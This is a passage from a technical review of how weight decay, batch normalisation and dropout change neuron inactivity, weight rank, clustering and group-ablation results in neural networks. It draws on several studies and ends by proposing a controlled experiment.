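These results describe the minimum of the penalised loss, which training may never reach. Neyshabur and colleagues' equivalence guarantees only a solution with at most one more neuron than there are training examples. For CIFAR-10 that limit would be 50,001 neurons, far more than any layer in the networks discussed here has, so it doesn't constrain them.

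*Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) trains small networks with one hidden layer to reproduce a single image. As expected, only a few neurons contribute significantly to the result when weight decay is strong. Many more contribute when there is no weight decay, and their individual contributions look random.

### How neurons converge during training

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, follow the process over time in a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons, which they train to fit a curve through four points. They start from large random weights and apply decay to all weights and biases. Three stages follow:

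1. **Fitting:** The network fits the points quickly, while the neurons still point in widely scattered directions. A neuron's direction is the ratio of its incoming weight to its bias, which decides where it becomes active.
2. **Compression:** Decay shrinks the neurons' strengths until they level off, at around 16,000 passes through the data.
3. **Condensation:** The directions of the surviving neurons draw together into a small number of tight groups by 80,000 passes.

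Neurons that share a direction compute multiples of the same function, so the network behaves as if it were much narrower. The equations behind the experiment also confirm that the gap between each neuron's squared incoming and outgoing norms shrinks exponentially, which balances the two, and that a neuron initially inactive on all the data keeps its direction while its weights shrink.

The same equations suggest that weight decay preserves the relative strengths of balanced copies of a neuron. Once a neuron is balanced, the relative rate at which its strength changes depends only on its direction and the sign of its outgoing weight. Two copies therefore grow or shrink by the same factor, so if one starts three times as strong as the other, it stays three times as strong.

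This account is strong, but it covers a very small problem. The network has one input and one output, the theory assumes infinitely small training steps, and in further experiments the neurons settled on more directions than the target curve needed. Condensation also took far longer than fitting. An image classifier trained for a few hundred passes over its data might stop long before any similar condensation has finished, although it takes many more steps per pass.

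### Batch normalisation changes the argument

Most modern convolutional classifiers use batch normalisation, for which the rescaling argument no longer works as stated. For a neuron with weighted sum z = w·x, the output is

ReLU(γ(z − μ)/σ + β)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the mini-batch, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift. Doubling w doubles z, μ and σ together, so the output stays the same. The outgoing weights do not have to compensate.

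Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concludes that an L2 penalty on normalized weights does not make the learned function simpler. The penalty instead changes the speed of learning. When the norm ‖w‖ of a weight vector is small, a step of a given size changes the vector's direction more, and the gradient is also larger. The effective learning rate is therefore α/‖w‖², where α is the nominal learning rate, so halving the weights quadruples it.

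*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) explains that gradient steps under normalisation are perpendicular to the weights and so always lengthen them. Decay shortens them, and the norm settles where the two effects balance. In van Laarhoven's simplified model of SGD, this norm is proportional to the fourth root of α/λ′, where α is the learning rate and λ′ is the penalty coefficient. Raising λ′ sixteenfold would therefore halve the norm and quadruple the effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven fixed the norms at 1 after every step in a small CIFAR-10 network, changing the penalty coefficient had almost no effect, except at large values.

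If the learned scale γ reaches zero, however, the channel outputs ReLU(β) on every image and so no longer carries any information. This output is zero if β is negative or zero, and otherwise a positive constant, which normalisation in the next layer mostly subtracts.

Van Laarhoven did not penalise the scales in his main experiments, and reports that penalising them made no difference in preliminary ones. He points out that shrinking the scales does not change the function if the next layer normalises its inputs again. That is true when all the scales and shifts in a layer shrink together, but not when one channel shrinks relative to its neighbours and nothing compensates. Whether a channel disappears then depends on the balance during training between decay and the gradient for its scale.

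### Inactive filters in convolutional networks

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this contest in a network with batch normalisation and ReLU. The network had seven convolutional layers, with 1,856 filters between them, followed by two fully connected layers. They trained it with mini-batches of 40 images for 250 passes, then for another 75 at a tenth of the learning rate. The initial rate was 0.1 for SGD with a momentum of 0.9, and 0.001 for Adam.

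A filter counted as inactive by activation if its output never exceeded 10⁻¹² anywhere on any training image, and as inactive by scale if its scale γ was between −0.001 and 0.001. The two counts agreed closely, and much looser thresholds gave similar results. Setting these filters to zero did not affect the test error.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, using the scale criterion and averaging over three runs.

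| L2 penalty coefficient | SGD: inactive filters | SGD: test error | Adam: inactive filters | Adam: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% | 48% | 10.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 70% | 10.5% |
| 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 83% | 13.1% |
| 0.002 | 54% | 30.9% | 86% | 14.7% |

Almost no filters became inactive without a penalty, so the penalty clearly caused most of the inactivity. With Adam, 70% of the filters became inactive at the setting that gave the lowest error. With SGD, filters became inactive only when the penalty was strong enough to reduce accuracy.

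The same coefficient pulls parameters toward zero with different strength under the two optimisers, as the arithmetic for Adam showed. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, a scale of 1 could shrink to zero in about 1,000 steps, which is less than one pass through the training images. Mehta and colleagues therefore also tried true, or decoupled, weight decay.

| Training method, coefficient 0.0001 | CIFAR-10: inactive filters | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-100: inactive filters | CIFAR-100: test error |
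|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, L2 penalty | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, decoupled decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0% | 12.4% | 0% | 37.7% |

Switching from an L2 penalty to decoupled decay removes much of Adam's excess, but a 40-point gap remains on CIFAR-10. The two optimisers shrink weights at exactly the same rate in the last two rows. At that rate, a scale of 1 with no other gradient would fall below the threshold after about 69,000 steps, or 55 passes, so SGD had ample time to lose filters too. Its filters must have kept receiving enough gradient to survive.

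### The selectivity explanation

Mehta and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to selectivity. They call a filter more selective if fewer training images activate it, whatever the class of those images. An image counts as activating a filter if the filter's peak output on it exceeds a thousandth of the filter's highest peak on any image. This measure differs from the class selectivity index, which would be 0 for a filter that is active on a random 1% of every class.

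In the sixth convolutional layer, training with Adam produced negative shifts and positive scales, so the filters were active less than half the time. Training with SGD produced some positive shifts. More selective filters get a gradient from fewer images, so weight decay can shrink them more easily.

The location of the inactive filters fits this explanation. On CIFAR-100, training with Adam and a penalty of 0.0001 left 9% of the filters inactive in the third layer and 67% in the sixth, where filters are more selective. Training with SGD and a penalty of 0.001 left 82% inactive in the first layer and 6% in the sixth.

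Several other changes point the same way, all with Adam and an L2 penalty:

- **Harder tasks:** The network lost 70% of its filters on CIFAR-10, 47% on CIFAR-100 and practically none on ImageNet. To vary difficulty without changing the number of classes, Mehta and colleagues rendered 30 kinds of object against plain and cluttered backgrounds. The network lost 70% with plain backgrounds and 57% with cluttered ones.
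- **Narrower networks:** Halving the width of all layers but the first reduced the share from 70% to 51% on CIFAR-10, and from 46% to 10% on CIFAR-100. With a quarter of the filters in every later layer and half in the first, the figures were 23% and 0%.
- **Larger mini-batches:** Going from 20 to 160 images per batch lowered the share on CIFAR-100 from 57% to 29%. A filter that is active on 1% of images has a 33% chance of being active somewhere in a batch of 40, and an 80% chance in a batch of 160, so larger batches update it more often.
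- **A longer memory for gradients:** AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that does not forget large past gradients, lost 13% of the filters on CIFAR-100 at a similar test error, compared with 47% for Adam.

Leavitt and Morcos eliminated inactive neurons by using leaky ReLU, but here it only lowered the share from 47% to 41%, so the filters were not just stuck at zero by accident. Reducing the learning rate of the scales, which also weakens the penalty's effect on them, lowered the share to 33%.

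The evidence that decay causes inactive filters is strong, because Mehta and colleagues varied the coefficient directly. The evidence for the link with selectivity is weaker, because they did not vary selectivity on its own and did not establish why Adam learns more selective filters. The large effects also come mainly from networks with spare capacity. VGG-16 lost 83% of its filters on CIFAR-10 at the largest batch size, but only 7% (292 of 4,224) on ImageNet.

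The same mechanism may explain why about 180 of the 250 neurons were inactive in one layer of the CIFAR-10 networks that Amjad and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty. Like Adam, their optimiser, RMSProp, divides gradients by their typical size.

*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) is consistent with parts of this account but does not test the role of decay. It trains networks on long streams of tasks. Under Adam, 68% of second-layer neurons and 51% of third-layer neurons became inactive, compared with 32% and 23% under SGD. However, the Adam networks' outgoing weights grew tenfold, so shrinkage is probably not the main reason their neurons became inactive.

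*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) finds that the share of inactive neurons in a late layer rises towards the end of training, from 14% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100. Most of these neurons were inactive for some classes and active for others, so they are not strictly inactive, but they do show how selective a late layer can become. The increase was largest on CIFAR-100, whereas Mehta and colleagues found fewer inactive filters on that dataset than on CIFAR-10.

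### Low-rank weights

Much of the recent research on weight decay measures the rank of a layer's weights instead of counting neurons. The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build every neuron's incoming weights. Duplicate neurons and neurons whose weights have shrunk to zero can both lower the rank. For example, if 100 neurons are copies of two, the rank is at most 2. But a layer with low rank can still have many distinct neurons. Four neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a layer of rank 2, yet each responds differently after ReLU.

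Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, explain how decay can lower the rank. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one image always has rank 1. Decay makes the network gradually forget its starting weights and old updates, so what remains is mostly a sum of recent rank-1 updates. For a mini-batch of B images and a decay rate of λ per step, the weights, rescaled to norm 1, end up within a distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most about

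B log(2/ε)/λ

This bound is very loose. With a batch size of 128, ε = 0.3 and the decay rate of 0.00005 used earlier, it is almost five million. Galanti and colleagues had to use a batch size of 6, a much stronger decay and a layer of 10,000 neurons to get a bound below the width of the layer.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and counted the independent directions in each layer's weights that were at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest. Stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all reduced the count, though batch size made very little difference without weight decay. They saw similar trends in a fully connected network and a small vision transformer. The effect on test accuracy was marginal.

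Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove a related result for training that has settled, using a softer measure of rank that is low when a few directions dominate. The measure falls as the penalty grows, and all layers end up with the same norm, which is the balance condition for layers instead of neurons. Their theory applies even to networks that perform poorly. In small networks with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, stronger decay lowered this measure even when the network misclassified many of its training examples. A low rank therefore does not prove that decay has kept the useful patterns and discarded the rest.

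Newer work finds that the amount of decay is critical. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) reports that as decay increases, the effective rank of the learned activations drops sharply to 10, the number of classes in the task. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that stronger decay lowers rank, until the weights collapse, but notes that comprehensive evidence for larger networks is missing. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that in language models, the default coefficient of 0.1 leaves the attention weights close to full rank, and raising it to 1.0 roughly halves the rank of one of the two kinds of attention matrix measured.

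## How weight decay and other regularisers change which groups look important

Suppose a researcher trains one network with weight decay and one without, ablates the most active quarter of a layer in each, and gets different accuracy drops. The difference can arise in three ways:

- The network relies more heavily, or less heavily, on the same neurons.
- The grouping rule puts different neurons together, because weight decay has changed the activations or weights that the rule uses.
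- The group contains fewer active neurons, because weight decay has made some of them inactive.

The accuracy drop alone cannot distinguish between these changes, and they can occur together.

### An example with 100 neurons

In a hypothetical layer of 100 neurons, each neuron is active on at least some images. A researcher ranks the neurons by average activation and splits the ranking into four groups of 25. For simplicity, we assume all active neurons are equally important, so the damage from ablating a group depends only on its share of the layer's active neurons. With stronger weight decay, 60 neurons become inactive, and the other 40 remain equally important.

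| Group of 25 | Active neurons before | Share of all active neurons | Active neurons after | Share of all active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active | 25 | 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| Second | 25 | 25% | 15 | 37.5% |
| Third | 25 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Least active | 25 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| Random control | 25 | 25% | 10 on average | 25% on average |

Before the change, ablating any group does as much damage as ablating its random control. Afterwards, ablating the top group removes two and a half times as many active neurons as ablating the control, and ablating either of the bottom two groups has no effect. The researcher might conclude that activity now predicts importance very well, although by assumption it does not predict which of the 40 active neurons matter most.

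Group membership may also change, depending on which neurons weight decay eliminates. If the 60 least active neurons become inactive, the top group keeps all its members. If weight decay instead eliminates 60 neurons at random and the rest keep their order, the new top group contains on average 10 neurons from the original top group, 10 from the second and 5 from the third.

To keep inactive neurons from distorting the result, the researcher can rank only the 40 active neurons and split them into four groups of 10. Each group then contains a quarter of the active neurons, as does a control group of 10 drawn from the same 40, so any remaining difference cannot be due to inactive neurons. The researcher still has to choose between comparing equal shares (25 of 100 neurons with 10 of 40) and equal numbers (10 of 100 with 10 of 40), which measure different things.

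### Four ways of training the same network

Amjad and colleagues compare regularisers most directly. They trained each of their fully connected layouts with no regulariser, with an L2 penalty of 0.0001, with dropout, and with dropout and batch normalisation together. In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, dropout removed 30% of the first hidden layer's activations at each step and 40% of the second's.

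Their largest difference between regularisers comes from the whole-network ranking described earlier. In the MNIST network trained with the L2 penalty, removing the 101 neurons with the lowest entropy did about as much harm as removing neurons at random. With dropout, it lowered accuracy by 51.2 points more than random removal did. This is mainly because the group contained different neurons, which with dropout included almost the whole first layer. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether dropout made any particular neuron more important.

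Ranking each layer separately avoids this problem, but the regulariser could still reverse the result. In the small Fashion-MNIST network trained with the L2 penalty, the rankings predicted damage in the expected direction, though less strongly than in the larger network. With dropout, the ranking by KL selectivity reversed in the first layer. Amjad and colleagues attribute this reversal to the layer's small size.

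They also found that neurons carried more information about the label with dropout than with the L2 penalty, and they interpret this as dropout spreading the information over the few neurons available. A weakness they describe in KL selectivity suggests another possibility. The measure uses only the class that a neuron distinguishes best, and this could be the same easy class for every neuron in the layer, in which case the ranking would ignore the other nine classes.

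With batch normalisation and dropout together, the order of removal barely mattered in most cases. In the first layer of the MNIST network, removing the 80 least selective neurons gave an accuracy within 0.3 points of random removal, while removing the 80 most selective lowered accuracy by 13 points. With dropout alone, ranking neurons by mutual information produced much larger gaps.

The measures may be part of the reason. Batch normalisation centres each neuron's sum on zero before applying the learned scale and shift. If the shift stays small and the sums are roughly symmetric, every neuron is active on about half of the images and has an entropy close to 1 bit, so there is little difference in entropy to rank them by. In an earlier version of their paper, Amjad and colleagues report that more neurons were active in the deeper CIFAR-10 layers with batch normalisation, and that each carried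 more information about the label. Ranking neurons is easier when it only requires separating active ones from inactive ones. Amjad and colleagues suggest increased redundancy as another explanation. They did not train any networks with batch normalisation alone, so its effect cannot be separated from that of dropout.

### A weak L2 penalty

In the Fashion-MNIST networks, the rankings predicted damage in the same direction with weight decay (an L2 penalty) as without any regulariser. Amjad and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, so this does not show that weight decay has no effect on the rankings.

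The penalty may have been too weak to change most of the weights. The networks trained on 48,000 images in mini-batches of 32, or 1,500 steps per pass, for at most 30 passes. With plain gradient descent, their learning rate of 0.001 and penalty of 0.0001 would shrink each weight by a fraction of 0.0000001 per step, which is less than half a percent over all 45,000 steps.

Their optimiser, RMSProp, makes the penalty much stronger for weights that get almost no gradient from the task, as the previous section explained for Adam. This probably leaves most of the useful neurons nearly unchanged but makes some rarely used neurons inactive, which would mostly change the number of active neurons in each group.

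The deeper CIFAR-10 layers did contain many inactive neurons. The table gives approximate counts that Amjad and colleagues read from their ablation curves.

| Network and regulariser | Layer | Neurons in the layer | Top-ranked neurons that suffice for full accuracy | Top-ranked neurons to remove before accuracy falls to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 penalty | Third | 250 | 70 | 70 |
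| CIFAR-10, L2 penalty | Fourth | 500 | 100 | 250 |
| Funnel, L2 penalty | Fourth | 250 | 30 | 70 |
| Funnel, dropout | Third | 500 | 50 | 150 |

The gap between the last two columns is a sign of redundancy. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 100 neurons are enough, but the network still partly works until about 250 are removed.

Some neurons were also inactive with dropout. In the funnel network's fourth layer, only about 25 neurons were active with dropout, fewer than the 70 that had to be removed with the L2 penalty. Without matching counts for unregularised networks, we cannot tell how many neurons were inactive because of the L2 penalty.

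Other layers of the funnel network also behaved differently under the two regularisers. With dropout, removing neurons at random from the first layer did less harm than removing them from either end of any ranking, which suggests that neurons in the middle of the rankings mattered most. With the L2 penalty, entropy still predicted damage in that layer.

In the second layer of the L2 networks, once the top-ranked neurons were gone, removing those ranked 500th to 600th by mutual information or KL selectivity oddly raised accuracy. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the damaged layer had been sending conflicting information, although they admit that this may seem far-fetched. The dropout networks showed no such recovery.

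### Dropout protects up to a point

Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout only partly protects a network from depending on single neurons. A network that memorises its training images can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several neurons, and training encourages only as many copies as the dropout rate requires.

Storing copies of a fact in several neurons protects it almost completely when few neurons are removed, but much less when many are. Suppose three neurons hold copies of the same fact. Removing 20% of the neurons at random removes all three with a probability of about 0.2³, or 0.8%. Removing half raises the probability to 12.5%, and removing 80% raises it to 51%.

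To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either true or completely shuffled labels. All the networks lost very little training accuracy until the share of ablated neurons reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels were much more sensitive to ablation than those trained on true labels. This result supports the argument about copies.

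Among the networks trained on true labels, those with all three dropout rates were similarly robust to ablation. Tripling the strength of a regulariser can therefore leave the ablation curve almost unchanged, at least on an easy task. The dropout networks trained for 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 640 for the other MNIST networks, so comparing them with networks trained without dropout would mix the effects of dropout and longer training.

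### Batch normalisation spreads the work

Batch normalisation had a clearer effect. Morcos and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with it and four without, then ablated each network's channels in 10 random orders. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation. Their channels were also less class-selective but carried more mutual information about the label, so each channel tended to help with several classes.

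Some of this difference may come from the number of active channels. Morcos and colleagues mention that the networks without batch normalisation contained inactive channels. Randomly ablating half the channels removes about half of the active ones in either kind of network, but a network that starts with fewer active channels has fewer left to compensate.

Zhou and colleagues tested both regularisers on their scene-recognition AlexNet, again ablating one channel at a time.

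| Network | Change from the baseline | Overall accuracy | Largest class drop per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None (dropout in two fully connected layers) | 50.6% | Above 10 points for more than half of the channels in the fifth convolutional layer, and up to 50 points |
| Batch normalisation | Added to all five convolutional layers | Similar | Smaller in all the layers |
| Channel dropout | 50% of channels in the fifth convolutional layer | 2% lower | Much smaller in the fifth layer, larger in the fourth |

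The dropout result shows that testing one layer alone can be misleading. A researcher who ablated only the fifth layer would conclude that dropout had made the network less dependent on single channels, but part of that dependence had moved to the fourth layer. Dropout also greatly reduced the number of fifth-layer channels that matched a recognisable visual concept, such as an object or a texture.

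Hayne and colleagues also suggest that batch normalisation is one reason damage was spread more widely over the activity grid in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 than in AlexNet and VGG16. However, they say the networks that use it are MobileNetV2 and VGG16. Standard VGG16 has no batch normalisation and ResNet101 does, which would fit their explanation better.

### How penalties change clusters of connected neurons

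A regulariser can also change which neurons a clustering method groups together. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and divided each network into 12 clusters by the strength of its weights. They compared training without a regulariser to training with dropout, an L2 penalty or an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.00005.

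The table gives the normalised cut (n-cut) on MNIST before pruning, averaged over five networks per row. A lower n-cut means better-separated clusters. For comparison, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks too.

| Regulariser | n-cut | n-cut with shuffled weights | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
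| None | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |

Both penalties lowered the n-cut, but more so for the shuffled weights, and the trained networks ended up less separable than a random arrangement of the same weights. The clusters were weak with or without a penalty. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the probability that an edge leaves its cluster, which is 84% with no regulariser and 80% with the L2 penalty.

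Inactive neurons could explain this pattern. If a penalty leaves a few dozen active neurons in each layer, nearly all the large weights connect those neurons to one another, in a dense block that is hard to divide. Shuffling scatters the large weights over all 256 neurons, which makes them easier to separate. Filan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Pruning the networks to a tenth of their weights changed the comparison again. The MNIST networks trained with the L2 penalty had an average n-cut of 8.34, compared with 8.60 for the shuffled weights, and three of the five had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. Filan and colleagues write that neither penalty lowers the n-cut after pruning. However, their average n-cuts with the L2 penalty are still lower than those for unregularised networks, at 8.34 against 8.88 on MNIST and 8.52 against 8.69 on Fashion-MNIST.

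The results for fully connected networks do not hold for convolutional ones. In small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, the L2 penalty had the opposite effect before pruning, lowering the n-cut from 10.69 to 8.05, far below the shuffled value of 10.25. After pruning, the n-cut was 10.75, well above the shuffled value of 9.76.

In a larger convolutional network, a version of VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and then pruned, Filan and colleagues tested dropout and the L2 penalty separately and together:

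| Pruned VGG | n-cut without L2 penalty | n-cut with L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 8.13 (shuffled: 3.60) | 8.70 (shuffled: 1.73) |
| With dropout | 6.34 (shuffled: 7.98) | 6.14 (shuffled: 7.99) |

Dropout changed the n-cut a lot, with or without the L2 penalty. Adding the L2 penalty changed it only slightly, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. So the effect of an L2 penalty on clustering depends on the layout, on pruning and on the other regularisers.

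The L2 penalty also caused a problem for the clustering method. Some fully connected networks had an n-cut close to zero because the algorithm split off small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest. A disconnected group adds nothing to the n-cut, however few neurons it contains. Filan and colleagues wanted to measure the bulk of the network, so they retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. Their averages therefore exclude some of the networks the penalty affected most.

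Removing a group of neurons that is almost disconnected from the rest of the network should do almost no damage, while its random control probably contains some neurons that the network uses. If weight decay produces more such groups, the average cluster will look less important than its controls even if the remaining clusters have not changed. Filan and colleagues did not ablate any groups in this study.

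### How penalties change clusters of similar neurons

Lange and colleagues varied the strength of the L2 penalty much more widely, from 0.00001 to 0.1 in nine steps, with no other regulariser. They trained other networks with a mild L2 penalty and either one of seven L1 strengths or one of 14 dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.7. They trained nine networks for each setting and used the modularity score Q to measure how well each layer divided into clusters of similar neurons.

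Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially in the first hidden layer and for similarity measures based on what drives the neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed. Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. They conclude that it makes the neurons within each cluster behave like near-copies of one another.

This suggests how dropout could make a cluster look more important while making each neuron in it look less important. Ablating one near-copy does little harm because the others remain, but ablating the whole cluster removes everything they share. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons would leave some copies of each kind. No one has yet tested this prediction by ablation in those networks.

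They had also expected the L2 penalty to have almost no effect on Q, but it raised Q modestly. They reasoned that rotating a layer's activations, so that each neuron becomes a mixture of the old ones, can destroy the clusters without changing the sum of squared weights, and that the penalty should therefore not favour clustered neurons. This argument probably fails because such a rotation changes what a ReLU network computes, so clustered neurons and mixtures are not freely interchangeable. As the previous section explained, the L2 penalty on ReLU neurons tends to favour few distinct neurons.

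The L1 penalty also had a modest effect, which Lange and colleagues found less surprising after seeing that both penalties had left similar shares of the weights close to zero. As either penalty grew stronger, the measures based on what drives the neurons gave more similar groupings, while those based on what the neurons affect became more sensitive to whether the similarities were normalised. A strong penalty can therefore make the choice of similarity measure matter less for group membership in the first family of measures and more in the second.

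Lange and colleagues put neurons with no measurable similarity to any other, including inactive ones, in a separate "unused" cluster before calculating Q. This prevents inactive neurons from forming or joining other clusters. The networks they discarded for low accuracy all had extremely strong regularisation.

### Confounds in comparing networks

Any comparison of ablation results between regularisers has to deal with several other differences between the networks.

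Accuracy before ablation may differ, which limits how far it can fall. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Mehta and colleagues, networks trained with SGD had a test error of 11.3% without an L2 penalty and 30.9% with a coefficient of 0.002. A group whose removal reduces both networks to chance would cause a drop of 78.7 points in one and 59.1 in the other. Dividing by the accuracy above chance corrects for this:

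relative drop = [Acc(intact) − Acc(S ablated)] / [Acc(intact) − chance]

The result is 1 for both networks. The loss is even harder to compare, because a penalty that shrinks the weights can reduce the network's confidence without changing any of its answers.

The optimiser can determine whether a penalty produces any inactive neurons. With a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, Mehta and colleagues found that 70% of filters were inactive with Adam and none were with SGD. In a layer of 100 filters that matched these averages, the most active quarter would contain 25 of the 30 active filters (83%) with Adam, but 25 of 100 (25%) with SGD. The same grouping rule and nominal penalty would therefore give very different results.

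If two networks start from different random weights, neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other, so a researcher cannot say that the same neuron became more important. Starting both networks from identical weights makes the comparison more reasonable, though the neurons may still take on different roles during training. The alternative is to compare whole distributions of accuracy drops over many networks.

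The number of networks trained for each setting affects whether a statistical test can detect a difference. Amjad and colleagues trained 35 or 50, Lange and colleagues nine, Filan and colleagues usually five, and Morcos and colleagues four for their test of batch normalisation. With five pairs of networks, the signed-rank test that Amjad and colleagues used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if all five differences point the same way. With six pairs, it can give one as low as 0.031.

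The replacement value may suit one network better than another, as it does when zero ablation meets a network trained with dropout. Batch normalisation adds a less obvious version of the problem. Zhou and colleagues ablate a channel by setting its weights and bias to zero. Without batch normalisation, the channel then outputs zero. If batch normalisation follows the filter, the output is instead

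ReLU(β − γμ/σ)

which is a constant that may be well above zero, unless the researcher also clears the scale γ and shift β. Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether they did this, so their two networks may have undergone different kinds of ablation.

Training time can differ too. Amjad and colleagues trained for 8 to 30 passes, choosing the number separately for each dataset and regulariser to get good accuracy without overfitting. This is sensible if the aim is to compare well-trained networks, but a longer run also gives weight decay more steps in which to act.

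### Weight decay on its own

None of the studies cited here varies weight decay alone over a range of strengths and repeats the same group ablation at each one. Several come close:

- Amjad and colleagues ablated groups with and without an L2 penalty, but at only one strength.
- Lange and colleagues tested nine strengths of the L2 penalty and formed groups, but did not ablate them.
- Mehta and colleagues varied the penalty and counted inactive filters, but the only group they removed was the inactive filters themselves.
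- Hod and colleagues ablated clusters in several networks, but did not vary the penalty within any one of them.

The missing experiment would start several networks from the same random weights and change only the decay rate, preferably using SGD or AdamW so that every weight shrinks at the same relative rate. To separate the three possible changes, the researcher would ablate three sets of groups in each network:

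1. Groups formed in the network without decay, applied to the neurons in the same positions in the other networks. Differences between networks would then reflect changes in reliance or activity, since the membership is fixed.
2. Groups formed afresh in each network by the same rule. Comparing these with the fixed groups would show how much changes in membership matter.
3. Groups formed afresh from active neurons only, with random controls also drawn from active neurons. This would remove the effect of inactive neurons on the comparison with controls.

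Running each ablation twice, once replacing activations with zero and once with their mean, would show whether the result depends on the replacement value. Combining six decay rates with six sets of starting weights would require training 36 networks, far fewer than the 270 that Lange and colleagues trained.
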